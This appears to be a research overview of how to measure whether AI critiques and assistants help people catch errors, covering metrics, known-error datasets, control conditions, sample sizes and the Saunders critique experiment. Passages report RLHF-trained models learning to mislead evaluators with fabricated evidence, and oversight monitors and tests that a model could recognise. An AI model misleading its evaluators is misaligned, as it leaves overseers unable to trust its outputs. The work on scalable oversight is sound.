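# How much AI assistance improves human error detection: measuring and judging the gain

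## What is measured when AI helps people find errors

In AI-assisted error detection, an AI system helps a person find mistakes in a piece of work, often one that another AI system produced. The help can be a written criticism, a set of search results or a suggested verdict. To test whether the help works, researchers compare people who judge items with it (the assisted condition) to people who judge the same kind of item without it (the unassisted condition). The same experiment can show a large gain, a tiny gain or a reason to leave the person out altogether, depending on what the researchers count.

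People check AI output during training, evaluation and monitoring, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study. A common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, developers train a second model to imitate those ratings, and they then adjust the first model until the second rates its answers highly. The first model can therefore be rewarded for an error that the raters overlook. In evaluation, people judge a sample of outputs so that the developer can estimate how often the model is right. Monitoring covers models already in use. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had run an automated monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts,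 many of them from deliberate tests, and those went to staff for review.

### Why checking gets harder

Review is difficult partly because there is so much to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completes. By April 2026 the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled, the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61, and the share of changes that any human reviewed had fallen from 89% to 68%. The share of changes on which a person left a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, but a count of reversals misses defects that nobody has noticed yet.

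Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, add to the load. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent's plans, tool calls and intermediate results arrive faster than its overseer can read them, and that people who must approve step after step stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper also argues, without measurements, that a feedback loop is possible. If a developer treats tired people's approvals as a sign of success and trains on them, the next model will produce more of the confident, skimmable summaries that tired people approve.

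In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with RLHF and had people judge answers from before and after the training. Evaluators had three minutes for each question about a long passage. The training hardly changed how often the answers to these questions were right, but in one version of the experiment evaluators approved 65.1% of the wrong answers after training, compared with 41.0% before. After training, the wrong answers included better-chosen, and sometimes fabricated, supporting evidence. The models were much smaller than current ones and the evaluators had limited time, so the effect may not be the same size in other settings.

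Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when developers optimise a model for human approval, the errors that remain are mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that AI mistakes may not resemble human ones. In their example, a research agent writes a test for hidden misbehaviour in another model and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to make that mistake, so a human reviewer is unlikely to look for it.

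### What the assistant contributes

The proposed remedy is to give the checker an AI system too. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) was an early statement of the idea that an assistant should point out flaws, help people understand the work and answer their questions. The basic unit of such help is the critique, a written statement that a piece of work has a particular flaw. The person can then check that part of the work.

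Jain and colleagues built a different kind of assistant, which checks facts. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, picks out quotations, reasons about them, and rates both the claims and the sentence. Its confidence figure is the share of repeated runs that agree on the rating. An experimenter can show the person checking the sentence all of this or only part, such as the search results without the rating.

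Programmers already use this kind of help when they review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those who described how they use AI in code review, 79% used it to understand a change, and 46% had it draft comments and then chose which ones to post. Most respondents (78%) thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% thought it had made them worse. These opinions do not establish that anyone caught an error they would otherwise have missed, and reviewers are poor judges of what they have missed.

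### How people fare without a checking assistant

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks each, in two rounds of three. A coding agent wrote the code, and the experimenters planted defects in four of the six tasks. Two tasks had a blatant defect, which made the supplied checks fail, and two had a silent defect, which broke a requirement while the checks still passed. The code in the other two tasks was correct. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

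Participants found and repaired 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly lower for failures than for successes (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round, and 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second).

In one task, even a careful person could miss the defect. The agent had to write code that totals a member's charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The planted defect made the code ignore refunds too. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, nor would a reasonable test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund exposes it, because the total should be zero but isn't. This was the easiest of the six tasks, and 9 of 12 participants dealt with the defect. In the hardest, where the code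 merged back-to-back class times that should have stayed separate, 1 of 12 did.

Laziness explains little of this, since participants did some checking beyond the compulsory run in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 it addressed a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those it produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Participants then recognised the defect in 30 cases and repaired it in 26. In two other cases, they repaired it by inspecting and editing the code by hand. After participants saw their first-round results, the repair rate rose from 28% to 51%, but Dissanayake and colleagues found no sign that confidence had become a better guide.

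Detection rates ranged from 8% to 75% across only six defects, so the 39% figure applies to this set and does not estimate how well reviewers perform in general. The experiment also had no separate checking assistant, and the only AI help available was the agent that had written the code. The result does show that people need help with errors of this kind, and that their confidence is not a substitute for counting the errors they caught.

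### The basic quantities

Such a count requires work whose flaws the experimenter already knows. The *flaw-finding rate* is the share of those flaws that a reviewer reports. (The 39% above is slightly stricter, because participants had to repair the defect as well as notice it.) A reviewer could score 100% by flagging everything, so the experimenter must also count *false alarms*, which are reported flaws that don't exist or sound pieces of work that the reviewer marks as wrong. *Verdict accuracy* combines the two as the share of all items, sound and flawed, on which the reviewer's final judgement is right.

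Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured both missed flaws and false alarms. They showed 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model (a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result). The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions, so their false-alarm rate was 26%. They caught only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as many as they would have by tossing a coin. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. With equal numbers of sound and flawed items, these rates give a verdict accuracy of a little over 61%.

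Terms vary between papers, which can be confusing. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong answer that an evaluator approves, which is a missed flaw rather than a false alarm.

Any mistakes in the answer key also carry over into all these figures. During testing for *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a set of physics problems for AI systems, the researchers at first marked several answers from OpenAI's model Astra as wrong. When the experts who had supplied the problems looked more closely, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers proved correct. A reviewer who had approved those answers would have been scored as missing errors.

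A gain can be expressed in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. If the flaw-finding rate rises from 40% to 60%, the gain is 20 *percentage points*, and the *relative gain* is 50%, since 20 is half of 40. A rise from 4% to 6% is also a relative gain of 50%, so a relative gain means little without the starting rate.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a model has produced 100 outputs, of which 40 are flawed and 60 are sound. One person reviews them alone, a comparable person reviews them with an AI assistant, and the assistant's model also judges them by itself.

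| Reviewer | Flawed outputs flagged (of 40) | Sound outputs flagged (of 60) | Right verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 16 | 6 | 70 |
| Person with help | 24 | 12 | 72 |
| Model alone | 30 | 12 | 78 |

A reviewer is right when they flag a flawed output or pass a sound one. The person alone flags 16 flawed outputs and passes 54 sound ones, for a total of 70 right verdicts. With help, the person flags 24 and passes 48, for a total of 72. The model alone flags 30 and passes 48, for a total of 78.

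The same data give three true results, depending on what is measured. The number of flaws people found rose from 16 to 24 with help, a relative gain of 50%. (OpenAI's 2022 report that people with critiques found 50% more flaws in summaries is a claim of this type.) The share of correct verdicts rose only from 70% to 72%, because the eight extra flaws came with six extra false alarms. The model by itself scored 78%.

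How far verdict accuracy moves depends on how common flaws are. In the example, help raises the flaw-finding rate by 20 points, from 16 in 40 to 24 in 40, and the rate of false alarms on sound outputs by 10 points, from 6 in 60 to 12 in 60. If *p* is the share of outputs with a flaw, and these rates stay put as *p* varies, then the change in verdict accuracy is

0.20 × *p* − 0.10 × (1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.4, this is 0.08 − 0.06, the two-point gain in the table. The gain is zero when a third of the outputs have a flaw. If only 10 in 100 had one, the same help would lower verdict accuracy from 85% to 78%, even though the person would still find 50% more flaws. Verdict accuracy also gives equal weight to a missed flaw and a false alarm. For a reviewer looking for security holes, a miss may do far more harm than a wasted hour, so the two-point gain understates the value of the help.

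The model's 78% is also not enough to show that the model should replace the person. On the totals alone it should, because it finds six more flaws than the person with help and raises the same 12 false alarms. But the totals don't show which flaws each found, and the person may have caught some of the ten that the model missed. If so, combining their verdicts might work better than using either alone. Researchers call it complementarity when people and a model together do better than the better of the two alone.

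An experiment on AI assistance should therefore test separately whether people find more errors, whether they judge better once false alarms are counted, and whether they add anything to what the model can do by itself. In the invented data, people find more errors with AI assistance, but their judgment barely improves, and the totals don't show that they add anything to what the model does alone.

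## Set up the comparison: known errors, control groups and sample size

Experimenters commonly establish where the true errors are in one of four ways. They plant the errors themselves, ask experts to label errors a model made on its own, rely on an existing answer key, or accept the majority view of several people working without help. Each method can distort the results, sometimes by more than the gain the experiment is meant to detect.

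### Planted flaws

When experimenters plant a flaw, they know exactly what is wrong and where. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers also told them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries.

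However, planted flaws may not resemble natural mistakes. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested AI peer reviewers by having a language model insert contradictions into 257 published AI papers. People who rated 50 of these contradictions judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the adjacent sentences and that 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A reviewer might notice that such a passage reads awkwardly but not understand the error.

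Teo and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that every system they tested did worse on real mistakes, taken from withdrawn papers, than on planted contradictions. Their own system found 41% of the planted contradictions when it wrote four reviews of each paper and 28% when it wrote one. It found 16% to 26% of the real mistakes, depending on how closely a review had to match the withdrawal notice. An older system, AI Reviewer, did better on the real mistakes, finding 9% to 14% of them compared with 6.5% of the planted contradictions. The withdrawn papers were also mostly in mathematics and physics, so the subject changed along with the type of error.

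Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, made a cleaner comparison by using the same 42 circuit designs for both types of error. Twelve AI models reviewed two versions of each design: one with a bug that a language model had made by itself, and one with a small planted change, such as a swapped operator. They missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Natural bugs may be harder to spot because they sit in code that a model generated to look right, whereas a planted change alters one visible symbol.

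*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a larger gap when it tested automatic checks on a system that turns questions into database queries. Checks that relied on an AI judge held back 70% to 90% of the answers with planted errors, but the overall score held back only 43.7% of the system's own wrong answers. Even that figure overstates how well the checks detect errors, because they also held back between a third and two-fifths of the unaltered correct answers.

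The reviewers in these three studies were AI systems, but in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) recorded how 917 programming students dealt with planted and natural bugs in AI-written code. When the first bug in a session was planted, students resolved it at the first attempt 89.9% of the time, compared with 51.2% when it was natural. This doesn't prove that planted bugs are easier in themselves, because the software planted a bug only after the AI had written a correct program, while natural bugs often arose from a student's unclear or mistaken request. Students also knew from failed tests that something was wrong, so the result measures repair more than detection.

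Planted flaws can also be harder for people to spot than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found this with their bugs, which is unsurprising because a person had already caught every natural bug in the set. The difficulty of either type depends on how the experimenter collected it, so it is safer for an experiment to include both.

Planted errors must also be detectable. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts, left in place the evidence that contradicted them, checked that a reviewer could detect each one, and scored the reviews against a fixed answer key. The number of errors per document should also be realistic. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave the reviewing systems one clean copy of each paper and three copies with four planted errors each, because a single copy with all twelve would have been unrealistically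 bad.

The clean copies allow only a rough estimate of false alarms, because a published paper may contain real mistakes that nobody has noticed. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which used 100 planted errors in 10 papers, gives no false-alarm rate and notes that experts would have to check each flagged issue by hand.

### Answer keys and majority votes

An answer key that is easy to make and looks objective can still contain wrong labels. For code, the key is often a set of tests, and a program that fails them counts as flawed. Mahmud started with 120 pairs of circuit designs, each with one version that passed its tests and one that failed. In six pairs, the "buggy" version worked as well as the correct one and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the AI reviewers had supposedly missed. When reviewers miss few real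 flaws, a few wrong labels can make up a large share of the apparent misses.

If the answer key records only whether each item is "sound" or "flawed", lucky guesses count as correct. In Mahmud's test, the model Llama 3.3 70B marked 74% of the buggy designs as buggy but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. An experimenter measuring whether people find flaws should therefore ask them what the flaw is.

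Someone must then decide whether the reviewer's description matches the known flaw. McAleese and colleagues did not tell their scorers whether a person or a model had written a critique, which kept opinions about AI from affecting the scores. The scorers also agreed with each other more often when they had a description of the known bug.

A majority vote among unaided people is a poor source of truth for this kind of experiment, because the errors of most interest are the ones that unaided people miss. If most people overlook a flaw, the work is labelled sound, and an assisted reviewer who finds the flaw is marked down for a false alarm. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected three unaided judgements on each of 3,957 items, on tasks that ranged from checking facts to spotting deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The most common answer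 matched separate reference labels on 62.5% of the items, so using it as the answer key would have mislabelled more than a third of them.

### FindTheFlaws: errors that experts have checked

Expert labels are usually better than a vote among non-experts, but they are expensive. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets for experiments on error detection. Each contains questions with long worked answers or arguments, some sound and some flawed, and information about the flaws.

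| Dataset | Subject | Where the flaws came from | Who checked them | Reliable items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians per question | 222 of 319 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Advanced science | GPT-4 drafts, most of which experts revised | 20 specialists, 17 with PhDs | 382 of 396 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science, engineering and finance | Errors that GPT-4 planted | The research team | 190 of 190 |
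| Python650 | Competition programming | Bugs that GPT-4 planted, and faulty arguments about the code | Two programmers per problem | 1,266 of 1,296 |
| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language) | Mistakes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 arguments | Two or three specialists per argument | 372 of 452 |

For the medical questions, each clinician chose an answer without seeing the key and wrote an assessment of GPT-4's reasoning. The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. In 97 of the 319 cases, neither clinician chose the answer in the key. The question may have been too hard, the key may have been wrong, or British and American medical practice may differ. Recchia and colleagues could not tell which, so they marked these cases as unreliable.

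In CELS, the specialists assessed every sentence, counting it as flawed if at least two of them objected to it and as ambiguous if only one did. Of the 4,843 sentences, 890 (18%) were ambiguous. Leaving these out makes the answer key more trustworthy but also makes the test easier, since the disputed sentences are probably among the hardest to judge.

Experts' judgements can also depend on what they expect to find. Before the last 170 medical questions, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model had answered only 20% of the set correctly. One clinician then agreed with the model on 57.6% of questions, down from 69.1%, and agreed with the answer key more often. The other clinicians, as a group, showed no significant change. This was not a controlled test, because the questions before and after the warning were different, but the result is a good reason to give all the experts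 the same information from the start.

Because the datasets specify what is wrong with the flawed answers, an experimenter can test separately whether people reject a flawed answer and whether they can identify the error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on eight AI models for the conference version of *FindTheFlaws*. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as some stronger models at telling sound answers from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error.

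One part of the programming set contains arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these, compared with a human expert baseline of 26%. Researchers could use such arguments to study whether people notice when an assistant's criticism is unsound. The collection also suits experiments in which non-experts judge answers that experts have already checked.

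*FindTheFlaws* provides material for experiments on assistance but does not measure whether people do better with help. GPT-3.5 and versions of GPT-4 produced most of the flaws, and newer models may make different mistakes.

### Which conditions to run

An experiment needs at least three conditions, as in the invented example: a person alone, a person with help, and the model alone. All three should use the same items and answer format.

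The model should also have the same resources when it works alone as when it helps a person. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the assistants had no web search, but the models working alone had it on two of the eight datasets. On those two, the people were compared with a better-equipped system than the one helping them.

A fourth condition can control for time and attention. A list of possible flaws gives people information, but it may also make them read more carefully or work longer. A control group could get the same amount of time and a generic checklist instead. If the group with AI help still finds more flaws, the content of the help is a more likely explanation than extra time or attention.

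A simple reminder can greatly improve error detection, at least for AI reviewers. Alharbi found that a short instruction to cross-check the manuscript raised the share of planted errors that two models detected from 12.1% to 22.2%. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early OpenAI experiment that set no time limit but recorded how long people took. People with help took about as long as those without, so extra time is unlikely to explain the results, although closer attention might explain part of them.

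Experimenters should randomly assign which reviewers get help and on which items. If reviewers choose when to get help, the more diligent ones may ask for it more often, and the experimenter cannot separate the effect of the help from that of diligence. Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons between conditions as observational rather than causal, so the small changes they report may be partly due to something other than the assistance.

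Reviewers also need texts they haven't seen before, because they may remember the errors in a familiar one. Saunders and colleagues had reviewers check summaries by a model, by a person working honestly and by a person trying to mislead, each with and without AI help, for a total of six conditions. They used six reviewers for each question, one per condition, and reassigned the task if a reviewer had already seen the text.

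Each person can also review some items with help and different items without it. This largely removes differences in skill between the two conditions, but the order of the conditions should be random. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants did much better in the second round, after seeing their first results. If every participant had received a new assistant for that round, the experimenters might have credited the assistant with the improvement.

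### Choosing items that leave room for a gain

If a model is right on 97% of items, even a perfect team can improve on it by only three percentage points. Shi and colleagues therefore looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and required at least 90% of the reference labels to be correct. They reviewed more than forty datasets and kept eight.

Results on such items do not carry over directly to ordinary work. If the model is usually right in practice, a gain in verdict accuracy on hard items could shrink or reverse, as it does in the invented example when few outputs are flawed.

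Selecting items that one model gets wrong also biases comparisons between that model and others. Recchia and colleagues chose medical questions so that GPT-4's answers disagreed with the answer key on 80% of them. Any other model is likely to look better than GPT-4 on that set, because the questions weren't selected for its mistakes.

This kind of selection also tends to pick out mistakes in the answer key. Suppose a model's answers differ from the key on 35% of items, and the key is wrong on 10% of all items. In the worst case, the model is right every time the key is wrong, so 10 of those 35 percentage points, or 29% of the model's apparent errors, are errors in the key. People scored as failing to correct the model on those items would have been right to agree with it. Some of the 97 unreliable medical questions may have entered the set this way.

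### How many judgements are enough

The number of judgements needed depends mostly on how large a difference the experimenter wants to detect. If *p*₁ is the rate without help and *p*₂ the rate with it, each condition needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent judgements. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%: if help makes no difference, the experiment will still appear to find one about once in twenty times. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that if the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the experiment will detect the difference about four times in five. The part in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many judgements.

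In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, reviewers found 45% of the flaws that authors had deliberately put into misleading summaries when they had assistance, and 27% when they did not. For a difference of that size, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4446 / 0.0324, or about 108 judgements per condition. The table below also covers smaller differences and the invented example in the previous section.

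| Difference to detect | Judgements needed per condition |
|---|---|
| Flaw-finding rate from 27% to 45% | 108 |
| Flaw-finding rate from 40% to 60% (invented example) | 95 |
| False alarms from 10% to 20% (invented example) | 196 |
| Verdict accuracy from 62% to 65% | about 4,000 |
| Verdict accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5% | about 9,100 |

The invented example had too few outputs for either comparison, with 40 flawed ones for measuring the flaw-finding rate and 60 sound ones for measuring false alarms. If 40% of the items are flawed, an experimenter who needs 108 judgements of flawed items has to collect about 270 judgements in each condition.

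The last row of the table matches the change Shi and colleagues observed with one of their two forms of assistance. They had only 3,957 items, but they used the same ones in every condition, which reduces the number needed. An item that is hard without help is often hard with it too, and the comparison depends on the items where the two conditions give different results. If the two conditions gave different results on 20% of items, about 3,900 items would be enough to detect a two-point difference.

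### Why repeated judgements count for less

The formula assumes that judgements are independent, but ten judgements by one person usually are not. More careful reviewers tend to do better on all ten, so ten judgements from one person contain less information than one judgement from each of ten people. A common correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of judgements per reviewer and *r* measures how similar one reviewer's results are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (identical).

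If each reviewer makes 10 judgements and *r* is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. Each condition then needs 205 judgements instead of 108, which takes 21 reviewers instead of 11. If *r* is 1, ten judgements from the same reviewer give no more information than one. This correction applies when each reviewer works in only one condition. When everyone works in both, differences in skill mostly cancel out.

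Repeated tests of the same item cause a similar problem, as Kwon (2026) found in *We Fixed the Scorer First* when comparing AI code-review systems. Each system reviewed eight pieces of code three times each, and every piece contained a planted defect. One system found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. If the runs were independent, a difference at least this large would have a 1.7% probability of arising by chance, below the usual 5% threshold.

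But the three runs on the same code often gave the same result. Across all the systems and pieces of code, all three runs found the defect or all three missed it in 21 of 32 sets. When Kwon compared the two systems on each of the eight pieces of code, one did better on five and they tied on three. The chance that all five would favour the same system by luck is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the threshold. Kwon concluded that the experiment needed 12 to 25 pieces of code, and that more runs on the same eight would not solve the problem.

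Other studies handle repeated judgements in different ways. Pădurean and colleagues tested for differences using only the first bug in each student's session. Alharbi had thousands of reviews but only 145 planted errors, so the analysis grouped the judgements by error. Experimenters can also limit the problem in advance by recruiting more reviewers and using more items, with fewer judgements of each item.

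## Count the flaws people find with and without model critiques

The claim that AI critiques help people find 50% more flaws comes from an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, who counted the criticisms people wrote of summaries with and without that help. For some summaries, they also knew which flaw a careful reader should find, so that part of the experiment is more trustworthy than the 50% figure. Later experiments have only partly reproduced the gain.

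### How the experiment worked

Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a news report, a Wikipedia article or a short story. In one example from the training data, the question was where a story about a king called Steve is set. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned the video game in which the story takes place.

OpenAI's contractors wrote the example summaries and critiques used to train the model. The researchers trained a single model to write both, so reviewers checking a model-written summary saw critiques from the model that had written it. Contractors also wrote pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading, with the same person writing both. The flaw in a misleading summary had to be serious and clearly wrong, but slow to find. The summary might contradict something that the text only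 implied, or leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook.

Reviewers had to write as many different critiques of a summary as they could, reading only as much of the text as they needed. They were told to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time.

For assisted reviewers, the model wrote eight critiques at different levels of randomness. The researchers removed duplicates and sorted the rest by the model's estimate of how helpful each was. Reviewers could see these estimates. They could also copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied.

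### How many more flaws people found

The 50% figure in OpenAI's announcement refers to summaries written by the model. Reviewers with help criticised 78% of these summaries and rated them 4.9 out of 7 on average, while reviewers without help criticised 54% and rated them 5.6. There was no answer key for these summaries, so the extra criticisms might have been correct, or reviewers might have accepted plausible criticisms of sound work.

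The misleading summaries allowed a better test, because the person who wrote each one had also written down its intended flaw (usually only one). That person then checked whether the reviewers had found that flaw and judged whether each critique was valid.

| Misleading summaries only | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaws found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
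| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid critiques per summary (calculated) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

Help raised the flaw-finding rate by 18 percentage points, a relative gain of about 67%. The paper's introduction also gives this gain as 50%, which understates it. The ± figures are one standard error, a measure of how far chance might move a result. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

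For two independent groups, the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. The gain is about two and a half standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. A 95% interval runs from about 4 points to 32, so the critiques may have made a small difference or more than doubled the rate. The correct interval may be slightly narrower, because reviewers in both conditions checked the same summaries.

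Standard errors of 5 points also imply that each condition had about 80 to 100 misleading summaries, which is close to the 108 judgements needed to detect a difference of this size reliably. If the true gain had been half as large, the experiment would probably have missed it.

### More invalid critiques too

Saunders and colleagues note that the share of critiques that were valid barely changed, at 71% with help and 73% without. This suggests that help did not make the typical critique much worse, but reviewers with help wrote more critiques, so they also wrote more invalid ones.

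Dividing the valid critiques in the table by the valid share gives the total per summary. Without help, people made 0.62 valid critiques and about 0.23 invalid ones, for a total of about 0.85 and a valid share of 73%. With help, they made 0.96 valid critiques and about 0.39 invalid ones, for a total of about 1.35 and a valid share of 71%. The help added roughly 0.34 valid critiques and 0.16 invalid ones per summary, or about one invalid critique for every two valid ones.

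Whether that is a good trade depends on how the critiques are used. An editor who checks each one against the text loses a few minutes to an invalid critique. But if a developer uses the critiques to train a model, the model may learn to avoid things that were never wrong.

The check also could not measure how often the help led people to find fault with a sound summary, because every misleading summary contained a flaw. The honest summaries might have made this possible, but nobody had established which of them were free of flaws.

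### Zero, four or eight critiques

Earlier in the project, the researchers had varied the number of critiques that reviewers saw.

| Critiques shown | Critiques found per summary | Minutes per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 6.27 ± 0.31 |
| Four | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 5.82 ± 0.27 |
| Eight | 1.31 ± 0.08 | 6.26 ± 0.27 |

The first four critiques added 0.32 to the number of flaws found and the next four added 0.25, so additional critiques were still helping at eight. With eight critiques, reviewers found 77% more flaws than they did alone, a larger gain than the well-known 50%. But these counts include invalid critiques, so they probably overstate the number of real flaws by a similar proportion to the main experiment.

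Reviewers took almost exactly as long with eight critiques as with none. They seemed slightly faster with four, but the 0.45-minute difference is about the size of its standard error. In the main experiment, reviewers spent about an extra minute for each additional critique they found.

The researchers also retrained the model to quote passages that supported its critiques, and the software highlighted these when a reviewer clicked on a critique. The quotations did not change the number of critiques found, but they saved reviewers a little under a minute. Simply highlighting the longest strings of words shared by the critique and the text saved almost as much time.

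### What the extra flaws were

Reviewers with help copied most of their critiques from the model, and they copied about as many as reviewers without help found by themselves. If the total was about 50% higher with help, then reviewers with help wrote only about half as many critiques of their own as those without it. The model's list seems to have replaced some of their searching as well as adding to it.

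Reviewers who saw model critiques found more minor, major and critical flaws, with the largest increase in minor ones. They also made many more complaints about missing information, but only modestly more about inaccuracies. The reviewers graded the severity of the flaws themselves, and these grades are not very reliable. When reviewers ranked critiques by helpfulness, they agreed with each other only about 75% of the time.

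A simple count gives a spelling mistake and a false claim equal weight. Two randomly chosen examples of the model's output, from a separate test of its critiques, include one of each. For a summary about human rights, all five critiques concerned the word "principals", which should have been "principles". Three gave the right correction, one suggested adding an "l" and one an "a". For a summary about the coronavirus, one critique pointed out that the summary claimed a navy ship was moving people away from outbreaks, which the article never said.

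Other features of the experiment probably made the gain larger than it would be elsewhere. The researchers chose texts longer than those in the model's training data because they wanted to see a larger effect. Reviewers have more chances to miss flaws in a long text, so critiques can help them more.

The critic had also learned from critiques by the same pool of contractors who served as reviewers, so it had learned what they count as a flaw and its suggestions were likely to seem reasonable to them. Saunders and colleagues describe this as using the model to make the contractors more careful at a task they already understood. Reviewers from an organisation with other standards might accept fewer of the suggestions.

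The task was easy, which may instead have made the gain smaller. People understood the subject well and needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Critiques might help more when reviewers can't find the flaws on their own in a reasonable time. But the critiques would then also be harder to check, so a larger gain on hard tasks is far from certain.

### Flaws the model could not explain

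A critic can help only with flaws it can put into words. Saunders and colleagues studied this by having the model choose the better of two answers in two ways. In the first, the model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was.

On the summaries, the scores led to better choices than the critiques did. The model apparently gave low scores to some poor answers without stating a problem that a person would recognise, and this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. Shortcuts may partly explain the gap. For example, the model might have given low scores to text in the style of a contractor whose summaries were often poor, which would make its scores more accurate without improving its critiques.

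The gap did not appear on addition problems or multiple-choice reading questions, where critiques worked better than scores. But in these tests, a computer program with the right answers screened the critiques so that wrong ones could do no harm, and human reviewers don't have that protection.

### A comparison task that showed no clear gain

Before counting flaws, the researchers tried a task in which reviewers compared answers. They hoped to show that critiques made one person's choices more accurate, and they used the combined judgement of five people working without help as the answer key.

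Critiques written by people improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, while those written by the model improved it only slightly, within the range of chance. Reviewers did make their comparisons faster, but measuring any effect on accuracy took so much labelling that the researchers abandoned the task. They switched to counting critiques partly because they expected this to be the easiest way to measure an effect.

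This answer key had the same weakness as a majority vote among unaided people, since it penalised reviewers for noticing what others miss. The problem would affect critiques written by people less, because they are more likely to mention what other people notice. The result therefore doesn't show that the model's critiques failed to improve people's judgement.

The 50% figure comes from the more favourable of two tests. A longer list of flaws helps training on human feedback only if it leads to better ratings or comparisons. In the main experiment, ratings fell, but without an answer key nobody could tell whether they had become more accurate.

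### Attempts to reproduce the gain

OpenAI's follow-up on code, by McAleese and colleagues, also found that people wrote more thorough reviews with a model's critiques than without. Results from other research groups are mixed. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) had 29 developers review short programs. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested six pharmacists on prescriptions for fictional patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) had 34 students inspect descriptions of what software should do. Most or all of the flaws in these three experiments were planted.

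| Experiment | Help | Result without help | Result with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Up to eight critiques | 27% of flaws found | 45% of flaws found |
| Tufano and colleagues | A review by GPT-4 | 50% of flaws found (median) | 50% of flaws found (median) |
| Ong and colleagues | Comments by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% of flaws found | 61% of flaws found |
| Broccia and colleagues | Open chat with ChatGPT | Baseline | Combined score about 8% lower |

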